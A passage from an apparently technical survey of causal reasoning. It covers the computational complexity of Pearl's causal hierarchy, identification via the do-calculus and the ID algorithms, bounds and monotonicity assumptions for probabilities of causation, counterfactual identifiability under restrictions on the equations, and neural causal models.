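Each of the two probabilities must be 1, so X has to differ from Y whichever value we give Y. The equation X := 1 − Y achieves this, which matches the true statement that for every y there is an x different from y. If X comes before Y, the sentence is unsatisfiable, because X can't depend on Y and no single x differs from both values. With more variables, such sentences can encode any formula with alternating quantifiers, and deciding whether those formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. L2 can enforce the causal order with an extra variable that acts as a switch. When the switch is on, each variable copies the one before it. All the other probabilities in the sentence are taken with the switch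 off.

The problem is in PSPACE because each event of L2 involves only one intervention. For each background setting, an algorithm can go through the interventions one by one, choose a result that fits the causal order, update a running total for each sum, and erase the result, so it never has to store the whole model.

**L3 is NEXP-complete.** An event of L3 can combine the results of different interventions in the same background setting, so the algorithm can no longer erase each result after using it. The proof encodes logical sentences of the form "there exist relations such that ...". A relation between 30 two-valued quantities is a table with 2³⁰ entries, each "yes" or "no". Dörfler and colleagues represent such a table by a variable R that must depend only on those 30 inputs. L3 can express this by requiring R to have the same value whether we fix only the inputs or all the other variables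 as well. Σ then imposes the requirement for every combination of values at once. L2 can only require R=1 to be equally probable under both interventions, so R could still differ between them in the same background setting.

### What multiplication changes

If a language has both Σ and multiplication, reasoning is again equally hard on all three rungs. Van der Zander and colleagues proved that L1 and L2 are then succ-∃R-complete, but left L3 open. Dörfler and colleagues proved the same for L3. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (Ibeling, Icard and Mossé, 2024) independently proved it too.

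| Arithmetic | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or sums | NP | NP | NP |
| Conditional probabilities or polynomials | ∃R | ∃R | ∃R |
| Comparisons or sums, with Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Polynomials, with Σ | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

The satisfiability problem for each language is complete for the class in the table.

We can always remove Σ by writing out the sums, which makes the sentence exponentially longer, and then use the older methods. This puts an upper limit on the complexity of all three rungs: NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, for comparisons and sums, and succ-∃R, the exponential counterpart of ∃R, for polynomials. L3 reaches the limit in both cases. For comparisons and sums, L1 and L2 stay below it because an algorithm can count, or handle one intervention at a time, without writing everything out.

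With multiplication, these shortcuts fail even for L1. Consider

Σ_x₁ … Σ_x₃₀ (2³⁰ · P(X₁=x₁ ∧ … ∧ X₃₀=x₃₀) − 1)² = 0.

This short sentence requires all 2³⁰ combinations of values to be equally probable, so it has no small model. A joint distribution can contain exponentially many unknown real numbers, and Σ can express exponentially many polynomial equations in them. With Σ, reasoning in L1 is therefore already as hard as the upper limit allows, so moving up to L3 can't make it harder.

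### Known graphs and unknown ranges

Researchers often know a causal graph and want to know what follows from it. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* studies languages with Σ when the graph is part of the input. Adding the graph never makes the worst case easier, because we can translate the original problem into one about a graph with an arrow between every two variables. With comparisons or sums, it makes both L1 and L2 harder. L1 becomes ∃R-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in ∃R, and L2 rises from PSPACE to NEXP.

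The mechanisms described above suggest why. A missing arrow can make two variables independent, and independence is an equation between products, so the graph adds multiplication to a language that lacks it. In L2, the graph can also specify that a variable depends only on certain inputs, which otherwise requires L3 to express.

The same paper studies the problem when only small models are allowed. For L1 with polynomials and Σ, this restriction lowers the complexity from succ-∃R to a class inside PSPACE.

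All these results assume that we know how many values each variable can have. The front-door formula, however, is correct however many levels of tar we distinguish, and we might want to prove such general claims once and for all. Ibeling and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every claim of this kind. They write conditional independence as

P(x ∧ y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z),

where x, y and z stand for any values of X, Y and Z, and the variables may have any finite number of values. In 2023, Cheuk Ting Li had proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a list of such independence statements implies another one. Ibeling and colleagues conclude that the natural logical setting for Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving causal effects from graphs, is undecidable in general.

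We can test such a claim for variables with two values, then three, and so on, and each test is decidable. This search eventually finds a counterexample if the claim is false, but it never ends if the claim is true, and there is no general way to know when to stop. The difficulty already arises for sentences of L1, so it doesn't come from causation. If we limit the number of values in advance, the problem becomes decidable, with the complexity given in the last row of the table.

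### Cases that stay manageable

Every problem in the table is at least NP-hard, so none has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. But this is the worst case over all sentences. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* uses parameterized complexity to search for easier kinds of sentences. Parameterized complexity measures running time by both the input length n and a second number k that describes the input's structure.

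A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that is a polynomial in n multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. A weaker result allows k to appear in the exponent of n. For example, if n = 1,000 and k = 10, then 2ᵏ · n is about a million, but nᵏ is 10³⁰.

For L1 with sums, the useful parameter is treewidth. We draw a graph that connects two variables whenever they occur inside the same P( ). Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree, and it is 1 for a tree or a chain. Suppose a sentence has 100 two-valued variables, and each P( ) contains at most two variables, which are neighbours in a chain. The joint distribution has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but we only need probabilities for the four combinations of values of each neighbouring pair, 396 numbers in all. Overlapping pairs must agree about the variable they share, and we can then always join the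 pieces into a full distribution. The conditions are linear, so we can solve them efficiently by linear programming.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if k combines the treewidth with the number of values per variable. Under standard assumptions, only the weaker result is possible if k is the treewidth alone. Neither result extends to L2 or to polynomials. Allowing interventions therefore makes reasoning harder for sentences with a tree-like structure, even though L1 and L2 with sums are both NP-complete in general.

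The paper shows that reasoning in L3 with sums is fixed-parameter tractable when k combines the number of variables with the number of values. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible response patterns, as with T in the drug example, and the conditions again form a linear program. The number of patterns doesn't depend on the length of the sentence, but it grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Five two-valued variables in a fixed order already have about two billion patterns, so the method is useful for long lists of facts about very few variables. Under standard assumptions, both parts of the parameter are necessary, even for comparisons in L1, and the result doesn't extend to polynomials.

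A linear program can't express "or" between inequalities, so adding "or" to the paper's grammar, which leaves it out, would need separate treatment. The results extend to languages with Σ if sums are nested only to a fixed depth, because we can then write them out. They can't extend to unrestricted Σ, again under standard assumptions, because the algorithm for L3 would then solve a NEXP-complete problem in exponential time without a certificate.

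### Why expressive power and cost differ

Expressive power concerns which models can be distinguished using a language's sentences, however long, while computational complexity concerns how much work a sentence of a given length can require. A more expressive language isn't necessarily harder to reason in. The L1 language with comparisons of conditional probabilities is ∃R-complete, although it can't express that a drug has a positive average effect, whereas the L3 language with sums can express the PNS and is only NP-complete. If ∃R is larger than NP, as most researchers believe, then adding conditional probabilities to L1 increases complexity more than moving from L1 to counterfactuals does.

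The difficulty comes from how many possibilities a computer may have to consider for a short sentence, and from how complicated the numbers in a solution can be. Interventions and counterfactuals add new kinds of possibilities, but without Σ a short sentence can mention only a few of them, and a short certificate can list the ones that matter. With Σ, a short sentence can refer to exponentially many interventions. The difficulty then also depends on whether we can treat them separately, as in L2, or have to compare them, as in L3.

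In practice, one language may be harder to reason in than another in the same complexity class, because a polynomial-time translation between them can make a sentence much longer.

The classes also don't measure how much evidence a conclusion needs. Records alone never determine what all interventions would do, but this doesn't make it hard to compute whether a causal claim follows from the records. Mossé and colleagues treat choosing causal assumptions as a separate task. It includes finding reasonable assumptions and translating them, for example from a causal graph, into sentences like the five premises of the front-door derivation.

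## Assumptions that let data answer higher-rung questions

We can treat causal inference as deduction from assumptions and data, with the data idealised as exact probabilities. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every SCM that satisfies these premises. Otherwise, more data of the same kind won't determine its value, and researchers need to add an assumption or accept a range of possible values.

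We can classify assumptions by the lowest rung whose language can state them. An L1 assumption, such as the independence of two variables, can't take us from records to interventions, because unlimited records already show whether it is true. An L2 assumption, such as "tar doesn't affect smoking", can take us from records to interventions, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the result of every experiment. To answer counterfactual questions that those results leave open, they need an assumption that L2 can't state, such as the L3 claim that a drug harms nobody. Other assumptions, such as that the equations are linear, can't be stated in any of the three languages but can have consequences on every rung.

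### What a missing arrow means

Researchers usually write their L2 assumptions as a causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues construct the graph of an SCM by drawing a point for each endogenous variable and an arrow from A to B if A appears in the equation for B. They join A and B with a dashed two-headed arrow if the equations for A and B share a background factor or have correlated ones.

In the treatment example, the graph has the arrows Z → X → Y, because blood pressure (Z) affects the prescription (X), which affects survival (Y). It also has a two-headed arrow Z ↔ Y, because natural resistance influences both blood pressure and survival. The graph leaves out everything else about the equations, including whether the drug helps.

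The assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence. Because there is no arrow from Z to Y, changing a patient's blood pressure makes no difference to survival once we fix the treatment:

P([x ∧ z]y) = P([x]y).

The missing two-headed arrow between X and Y means that no hidden factor influences both the prescription and survival. This would be false if doctors also based the prescription on how strong a patient looked.

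As we saw with diet, weight and cholesterol, the same graph encodes stronger assumptions on higher rungs. Yang and Bareinboim distinguish rungs 1 and 2 in this way. On rung 1, the chain X → Z → Y means only that X and Y are independent given Z, and the reversed chain means the same. On rung 2, X → Z → Y also means that changing Y doesn't affect Z, and that setting X has the same effect on Z as observing X. Yang and Bareinboim prefer the weakest reading that can answer the question.

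If a graph has no two-headed arrows, records settle the effect of every intervention. We write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and delete the factors of the variables we set. For the chain,

P(x ∧ z ∧ y) = P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | z), so P([x](z ∧ y)) = P(z | x) · P(y | z).

This gives the earlier figure of 0.82 for the noisy chain. For the reversed chain, we would delete P(x | z) instead, which gives 0.5.

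### Sentences that are valid on a graph

Ibeling and Icard call a sentence valid on a graph if it is true in every model with that graph. They borrow the idea from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. They consider only models where each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. A common cause must therefore appear in the graph as its own variable, even if nobody can measure it.

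To find the valid independence statements, we look at paths, which are routes along the arrows in either direction. A set W of variables blocks a path in two cases:

- The path passes through a member of W at which two arrowheads do not meet.
- Two arrowheads meet at some variable on the path, and W contains neither that variable nor anything it affects.

Two dice illustrate the second case. The dice are independent, and arrows from both lead to their sum. If we learn that the sum is 7, we can work out either die from the other, so conditioning on a common effect opens the path.

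W separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Ibeling and Icard note that the L1 sentence "X and Y are independent given W" is valid on a graph exactly when W separates X from Y.

Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, extends this to interventions. Each letter in its three rules can stand for several variables:

- **Rule 1** lets us ignore an observation: P([x]y | [x](z ∧ w)) = P([x]y | [x]w). The condition is that X and W together separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X.
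- **Rule 2** lets us replace an action with an observation: P([x ∧ z]y | [x ∧ z]w) = P([x]y | [x](z ∧ w)). The condition is the same separation after we delete all arrows into X and out of Z.
- **Rule 3** lets us ignore an action: P([x ∧ z]y | [x ∧ z]w) = P([x]y | [x]w). The condition is the same separation after we delete all arrows into X and then all arrows into those members of Z that don't affect W in the remaining graph.

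In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths that connect Z and Y without Z influencing Y. If X and W block all of these paths, the probability of Y is the same whether we observe Z=z or set it. In rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves the paths along which setting Z could change the probability of Y.

Ibeling and Icard express all three rules as L2 sentences. Each sentence is valid on a graph exactly when its rule's condition holds, so if the condition fails, some model with that graph violates the equation.

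In the treatment example, the rules justify the adjustment formula. Probability theory gives

P([x]y) = Σ_z P([x]z) · P([x]y | [x]z).

Rule 3 gives P([x]z) = P(z), because the drug doesn't affect blood pressure before treatment. Rule 2 gives P([x]y | [x]z) = P(y | x ∧ z), because blood pressure blocks the path X ← Z ↔ Y. Every remaining probability is in L1. The premises of the front-door derivation also follow from rules 2 and 3.

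### How far the rules reach

Some derivations are much less obvious. Suppose a clinic gives patients a test (W) and recommends a treatment based only on the result (Z). Patients decide whether to take it (X) and then recover or not (Y). One hidden factor influences the test result and the patient's decision, and another influences the test result and recovery. The graph is W → Z → X → Y with two-headed arrows W ↔ X and W ↔ Y.

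Adjustment can't isolate the effect of X on Y here. If we adjust for nothing, the path X ← Z ← W ↔ Y stays open. Adjusting for the test or the recommendation opens X ↔ W ↔ Y, because arrowheads meet at W and W affects Z. Bareinboim and colleagues instead use the do-calculus:

1. P([x]y) = P([x ∧ z]y), by rule 3. Once we set the treatment, the recommendation makes no difference.
2. P([x ∧ z]y) = P([z]y | [z]x), by rule 2. If the recommendation is the same for everyone, W blocks the only other path between treatment and recovery as long as we don't condition on it.
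3. P([z]y | [z]x) = P([z](x ∧ y)) / P([z]x), by the definition of conditional probability.

We can calculate both parts of this fraction by adjusting for the test result, which gives

P([x]y) = Σ_w P(x ∧ y | z ∧ w) · P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z ∧ w) · P(w).

The answer must be the same for every z. If the records give different answers for different recommendations, the graph is wrong.

Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are complete for this task, assuming every combination of values has a positive probability. If a graph makes an effect identifiable from records, whether in the whole population or a subgroup, some sequence of rule applications and ordinary probability steps reduces the effect to observational probabilities. The axiom systems are also complete, so we can derive the reduction from the axioms if we add the necessary instances of the rules as premises. Bareinboim and colleagues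 describe later work that extends completeness to combinations of records and experiments.

Given a graph, Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm either finds the reduction or shows that none exists. This is consistent with the undecidability result from the previous section, which concerns arbitrary lists of independence statements.

### A graph on which identification fails

The simplest graph on which identification fails has an arrow X → Y and a two-headed arrow X ↔ Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph. In both, half the patients choose a treatment, and the records show recovery in 25% of those who choose it and 80% of those who don't. The models differ in what would happen to patients who get a treatment they wouldn't have chosen:

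- In one model, everyone in this position recovers. If we treated everyone, 25% of the half who choose treatment and all of the other half would recover, which makes 5/8.
- In the other, only 25% of the patients who would have refused treatment recover when they get it. If we treated everyone, 1/4 would recover.

Both models have the same records and the same graph, so neither can tell us which answer is correct.

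Shpitser and Pearl proved that every failure is caused by a type of structure they call a hedge. A hedge is a group of variables linked by two-headed arrows, together with a smaller such group inside it. Influence from both groups flows to the same final variables, and the treatment is only in the larger group. In the two-variable graph, the groups are {X, Y} and {Y}.

Their proof uses coin flips. Let U be a fair coin flip, X := U, and Y := 1 if X and U differ and 0 otherwise. U affects Y both directly and through X, and the two effects cancel, so Y is always 0 in observational data, just as in a model where Y := 0. Setting X by intervention removes the effect through X, so Y becomes a fair coin flip in the first model but stays 0 in the second. The same cancellation works in larger hedges, and adding a little noise makes every combination of values possible.

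### Algorithms for counterfactuals

Shpitser and Pearl also give an algorithm for rung 3, called ID*. It takes a graph and the results of every possible experiment. They assume all these results in order to separate two problems: ID already deals with getting from records to experiments, so ID* only has to combine several hypothetical worlds. It works as follows:

1. Draw a copy of the graph for each world in the question, with the same background factors in every copy.
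2. Merge copies of a variable that must have the same value in different worlds.
3. Sort the remaining variables into groups linked by shared background factors. Different groups are independent, so their probabilities multiply.
4. If no group needs conflicting values of a variable, a single experiment gives the probability of each group. If some group does, report failure.

Take the smoking example, where smoking (X) affects cancer (Y) through tar (Z) and a hidden factor may influence smoking and cancer. How often would smokers have got cancer if they hadn't smoked? The actual smoking and the hypothetical cancer share a background factor, so they form one group, and the hypothetical tar is a group of its own. This gives

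P([X=0] Y=1 ∧ X=1) = Σ_z P([z](Y=1 ∧ X=1)) · P([X=0]z).

Neither group contains a conflict. The front-door premises let us replace both factors with observational probabilities. After dividing by P(X=1), the numbers from the front-door derivation give 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 20% = 21%. The recorded rate among smokers is 29%, so smoking accounts for 8 percentage points of that. The subtraction formula gives the same result when smoking has only two levels, but the ID* formula works for any number of levels.

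ID* fails on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for any graph with an arrow from X to Y. The two responses of Y share all their background factors, so they belong to one group, and that group requires both X=1 and X=0. Shpitser and Pearl proved that when ID* fails, the graph and all the experiments together don't determine the answer. Their result doesn't take into account how many values the variables have, and when a treatment has only two, subtraction can sometimes identify a quantity on which ID* fails.

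Few researchers have the results of every experiment. Correa and colleagues give an algorithm that accepts any combination of records and experiments, and is also complete. It handles nested counterfactuals by removing the nesting first. Suppose a hidden factor influences both exercise (X) and cholesterol (M), but none influences heart disease (Y) along with either of them. To find the direct effect of exercise, we need the risk if people exercised but kept their no-exercise cholesterol:

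P(Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}}=1) = Σ_m P(Y=1 | X=1 ∧ M=m) · P([X=0] M=m).

Records give the first factor, but the second requires an experiment on exercise. The experiment only has to measure cholesterol, so it needn't last long enough for anyone to develop heart disease. The formula relies on a cross-world assumption of the kind Robins and Richardson reject, because it treats a person's cholesterol in one world as independent of how their heart would respond in another.

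Conditioning can also make a question answerable. In the same example, the algorithm may be unable to identify the proportion of people who don't exercise but would have low cholesterol if they did. But if these people exercised, their risk of heart disease would be P(Y=1 | X=1 ∧ M=low), because the unknown proportion cancels from the numerator and denominator.

### When the answer is a range

Ibeling and Icard's own proof that L3 is more expressive than L2 uses two models that show how far apart the answers can be. In both, a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Treated patients have the outcome if U = 0. Untreated patients have it if U is 1 or 2 in the first model, and if U is 0 or 1 in the second. Both models therefore have

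P([X=1] Y=1) = 1/3 and P([X=0] Y=1) = 2/3.

Let s be the PNS, the proportion of patients who would have the outcome only with treatment. The two probabilities and the fact that all proportions add up to 1 fix the rest in terms of s:

| Patients who would have the outcome | Proportion | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with treatment | s | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only without treatment | 1/3 + s | 2/3 | 1/3 |
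| Either way | 1/3 − s | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither way | 1/3 − s | 0 | 1/3 |

No proportion can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 1/3. The first model has a PNS of 1/3 and the second has a PNS of 0, so no narrower range follows from the experiments.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, derived the narrowest possible range when researchers have both records and a trial. With p = P([X=1] Y=1) and q = P([X=0] Y=1), the PNS is at least the largest of

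0, p − q, P(Y=1) − q, and p − P(Y=1),

and at most the smallest of

p, 1 − q, P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) + P(X=0 ∧ Y=0), and p − q + P(X=1 ∧ Y=0) + P(X=0 ∧ Y=1).

One lower limit that uses records is the amount by which survival would fall if nobody got the drug, because the drug must be saving at least that many people now. The third upper limit holds because everyone whom the drug would save is either a treated survivor or an untreated patient who died. The last limit follows because the PNS equals p − q plus the proportion whom the drug would kill, and those people are either treated and dead or untreated and alive. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that the range requires no assumptions about the causal structure.

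Observational records alone show only that the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) lies between 0 and P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) + P(X=0 ∧ Y=0), according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025). In the treatment example, that range is 0–69.8%, and adding trial data narrows it to 4.2–15.2%.

A causal graph can do better, even without the trial. Blood pressure blocks the only misleading path, so within each blood-pressure group the records show what would happen with and without the drug:

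- Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75% of the population. With the drug they all survive, and without it 70% do. The drug therefore saves exactly 30% of them, or 7.1% of the population.
- Among the others, only 1.64% would survive with the drug. The drug could save all of these or none, which is at most another 1.25% of the population.

The PNS is therefore between 7.1% and 8.4%, and its true value is 7.5%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* develops methods to narrow the range when researchers know only parts of the graph. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit formulas for similar limits when treatments and outcomes have more than two values.

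### Monotonicity

To get an exact PNS, researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that the treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone:

P([X=1] Y=0 ∧ [X=0] Y=1) = 0.

This is an L3 assumption. It makes the PNS equal the average effect p − q, because there are no harmed patients to subtract from the saved ones.

Model B, the two-coin model in which a treatment saves some patients and harms none, is a suitable example. If everyone got the treatment, 3/4 would survive, and if nobody did, 1/2 would. Records and a trial alone put the PNS between 1/4 and 1/2. With monotonicity, it is exactly 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) also become exact:

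PN = (P(Y=1) − q) / P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) = (1/2 − 1/2) / (1/4) = 0

PS = (p − P(Y=1)) / P(X=0 ∧ Y=0) = (3/4 − 1/2) / (1/4) = 1.

Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's exact values remain valid as lower bounds. A researcher who doubts the assumption can therefore still say "at least".

Ibeling and Icard's two models rule monotonicity out. In the table, the proportion who would have the outcome only without treatment is 1/3 + s, so the treatment prevents the outcome in at least a third of patients. Using the formula anyway would give a PNS of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. More generally, monotonicity requires

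p ≥ P(Y=1) ≥ q,

since giving the treatment to more people could then never make the outcome rarer. Here that would mean 1/3 ≥ 1/2 ≥ 2/3. The opposite assumption, that the treatment never causes the outcome, is consistent with the numbers and makes the PNS exactly 0, as in the second model.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls monotonicity "plausible (though untestable)", but numbers like these refute it.

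Weaker assumptions can narrow the range of possible values without giving an exact one. For example, we might assume that patients who would have the outcome with treatment are at least as likely as other patients to have it without treatment. In Ibeling and Icard's example, at least 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of patients would then have the outcome either way, so the PNS is at most 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. This excludes the first model, where each patient's two responses are opposite. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) uses assumptions of this kind for outcomes such as blood pressure, where exact identification is generally impossible, and finds that they can narrow the range substantially.

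*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) weakens monotonicity for cases of real chance, assuming only that the treatment never lowers anyone's probability of the outcome. Suppose a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 75%, and chance decides the two responses independently. Then the PNS, the share of patients who would recover with treatment but not without it, is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. Under ordinary monotonicity, it would equal the average effect, 25%. In general, the weaker assumption places the PNS in a range whose lowest value is the one ordinary monotonicity gives.

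We can also assume monotonicity at every step between cause and outcome. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) considers someone who was exposed to a cause and for whom we know the value of every variable in the model. If the exposure and everything it affects are two-valued, and increasing an affected input never lowers a mechanism's output, the probability that the exposure was responsible is exactly the lower limit we would get without assuming monotonicity.

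### Assumptions about the form of the equations

A graph says nothing about the form of the equations. If we restrict the form, records can sometimes reveal the graph itself.

Suppose X and N are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y := X + N. A linear model in the reverse direction, X := bY + N′ with N′ independent of Y, cannot produce the same distribution. N′ would have only one possible value when Y is 2, because X must then be 1, but two when Y is 0, because X can then be −1 or 1, so N′ would depend on Y.

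If X and N instead have standard normal (Gaussian) distributions, the reverse model X := Y/2 + N′ fits perfectly, with N′ independent of Y. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that records determine the whole graph and all the coefficients if the equations are linear and recursive and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that records never determine the effects of interventions, because that theorem lets rival models use any equations. Here, the causal information comes from the assumption that the equations are linear, with separate, independent noise terms. In the coin example, a card model can reproduce the records without any causal influence, but it violates that assumption.

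Linear equations also determine counterfactuals about individuals. If Y := 2X + N and we observe X = 1 and Y = 5, then N = 3, so Y would have been 7 if X had been 2. *CAFE* (2026) shows that a known graph and additive noise are enough under some technical conditions, even if the equations are nonlinear. Suppose students score 50 on average in an exam after studying for two hours and 65 after five, and one student scored 60 after two hours. If ability adds to the effect of studying and is independent of study time, this student would also have scored 10 points above average after five hours, which is 75. Moving a constant number of points from the effect of studying to ability would change neither the data nor this counterfactual, because the constant cancels out.

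*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) replaces additivity with a weaker assumption, that the noise is independent of X and that the outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the value of X. Each person then keeps the same rank when X changes, so a student at the 80th percentile of those who studied for two hours would, after studying for five, be at the 80th percentile of those who studied for five.

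Without the condition on rank, independent noise isn't enough to determine counterfactuals. In an example from that paper, X is a fair coin and U is uniform between 0 and 1. Both models have V := U when X = 1. When X = 0, the first has V := U − 1, which preserves everyone's rank, and the second has V := −U, which reverses it. In both cases V is uniform between −1 and 0, so the models give the same results for all observations and experiments. But if we observe X = 0 and V = −0.2, V would have been 0.8 under X = 1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

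Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for more general conditions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* distinguishes work that restricts mechanisms in this way from work that expresses counterfactuals in terms of a graph and the available distributions. An exogenous isomorphism is a relabelling of background settings that turns one model's equations into another's and preserves probabilities. Two models related in this way agree on all of L3, so to identify counterfactuals it is enough to find assumptions under which any two models that fit the data are related by such a relabelling.

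*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) applies this idea to mechanisms whose output doesn't always rise or always fall as the noise increases. One of its examples shows that some restriction is still necessary. X and U are independent standard normal variables. In one model Y := U, and in the other Y is U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, both models give the same joint distribution of X and Y. But for a case with X = 1 and Y = 2, the first model implies that Y would still have been 2 if X had been −1, while the second implies that Y would have been −2.

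Rank also has no obvious meaning when an outcome has several dimensions, such as blood pressure and heart rate together. If the noise follows a round, two-dimensional normal distribution, we can rotate it by any angle only for untreated patients. The distributions stay the same, but every patient's counterfactual changes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions under which counterfactuals can be identified from records in such cases, provided there is no hidden confounding. It draws on optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible by some measure. In one dimension, with squared distance as the measure, the optimal map keeps everyone's rank. In several dimensions it excludes the rotation, but the data don't show that real patients' responses follow the optimal map.

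## Neural networks built as causal models

The identification algorithms in the previous section turn a causal graph into a formula, and researchers then have to estimate each probability in it. Researchers can instead use neural networks to learn a whole SCM from data and calculate every answer with it. Neural networks can approximate any function as closely as we like, but this doesn't guarantee that a large enough network with enough data will find the right causal model.

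That conclusion conflates three things: whether a type of network can represent the true causal model, whether a trained network fits the data, and whether the data determine the answer to a question, so that every network that fits gives the same answer. Even if the first holds and the network fits the data perfectly, it can still be wrong about an intervention.

### What a neural causal model can represent

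Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define a neural causal model (NCM) as an SCM with two special features:

- Every equation is a feedforward neural network. Its inputs are the values of other endogenous variables and of background factors.
- Every background factor is a random number, spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The same number may feed into several equations, and this is how an NCM represents a hidden common cause.

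Each variable has its own network, so we can intervene on a variable by replacing its network with a constant. An ordinary generative network that produces all the variables at once has no such part to replace.

Xia and colleagues prove that if the endogenous variables have finitely many values, every SCM has an NCM that agrees with it on all three rungs. They illustrate the construction with diet (D=1 if a person eats many vegetables) and blood pressure (B=1 if it is high). Their SCM has four hidden binary factors, but these produce only six kinds of people. For instance, of every 256 people, 54 eat many vegetables and have high blood pressure only because of it, and 90 eat many vegetables and would have high blood pressure if they didn't.

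To build the NCM, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into six pieces, one for each kind of person, each as long as that kind's share of the population. A unit in a neural network can switch on when its input reaches a threshold, and two such units can detect whether the random number lies in a given piece. Further units then output the diet of that kind of person and how their blood pressure responds to it.

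The construction uses the true SCM, which a learner doesn't have. The theorem therefore guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Networks with the same loss

Suppose we have only the records from this example. Of every 256 people, 112 eat few vegetables, and 78 of these have high blood pressure. The other 144 eat many vegetables, and 54 of them do. Xia and colleagues give several small NCMs that reproduce these figures exactly.

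Two of them determine diet in the same way, with D := 1 if a random number U_D is at least 112/256. They differ in the equation for blood pressure, which also uses a random number U_B:

- **No hidden common cause.** Among people who eat few vegetables, B = 1 if U_B ≥ 34/112. Among people who eat many, B = 1 if U_B ≥ 90/144.
- **Harmful diet.** People who would choose few vegetables (U_D < 112/256) always have high blood pressure if they eat many, and otherwise have it if U_B ≥ 34/112. People who would choose many have high blood pressure only if they do eat many and U_B < 54/144.

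The table adds two more of their networks and the true SCM.

| Model | High blood pressure if everyone eats many vegetables | If everyone eats few | Effect of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause | 0.375 | 0.696 | −0.321 |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0 |
| Harmful diet | 0.648 | 0.305 | +0.344 |
| Lowest rate with many vegetables | 0.211 | 0.305 | −0.094 |
| True SCM | 0.469 | 0.656 | −0.188 |

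A common training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each record. All five models have a loss of 1.326 on these records (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible. Minimizing this loss therefore does not favor the true model over the one in which vegetables are harmful.

The neural causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this. For almost every SCM (all but a set of measure zero, as in the original hierarchy theorem), some NCM matches it exactly on a lower rung but differs from it on a higher one. This is because, by the expressiveness theorem, every rival SCM has an exact neural copy. A more flexible network does not solve the problem, since it can represent at least as many rivals.

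### Building in a graph

To exclude some of the rivals, Xia and colleagues build a causal graph into the NCM. Each variable's network takes as input only the variables with arrows into that variable, plus random numbers. Two networks share a random number only if a two-headed arrow joins their variables. The NCM has one random number for each group in which a two-headed arrow joins every pair of variables and to which no other variable can be added.

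In the treatment example, where the graph is Z → X → Y with Z ↔ Y, the network for the prescription receives blood pressure and its own random number. The network for survival receives the prescription and a random number that it shares with the network for blood pressure. Training changes the weights but not these connections.

If the graph is right, an NCM restricted to the same connections can still match the true SCM under every intervention. But an NCM may fit the records well even when the graph is wrong.

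A graph may also rule out too few of the competing networks. In the diet example, the true graph is D → B with D ↔ B. It rules out the network in which blood pressure affects diet but leaves the other three, so the rate of high blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables could be anywhere from 0.211 to 0.648.

Now suppose that vegetables affect blood pressure only through sodium intake, that researchers have measured sodium, and that no hidden factor influences it along with diet or blood pressure. The front-door formula then applies. A quarter of people who eat many vegetables have a high-sodium diet, and the formula gives a rate of high blood pressure of 0.75 if everyone had high sodium and 0.375 if everyone had low sodium. The answer is

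0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.469.

Every NCM that has this graph and fits the records gives this answer, even if its equations are very different from the true ones. We can therefore train one such network and replace its equation for diet with D := 1, without deriving the formula.

### Training for the highest and lowest answer

Xia and colleagues test whether a graph and data determine an answer by training two NCMs with the same graph on the same data. One is trained to give the highest answer that still fits the data, and the other the lowest. If both give the same answer, the effect is identifiable, and otherwise it isn't. The diet example should give 0.648 and 0.211 without sodium, and 0.469 from both NCMs with sodium.

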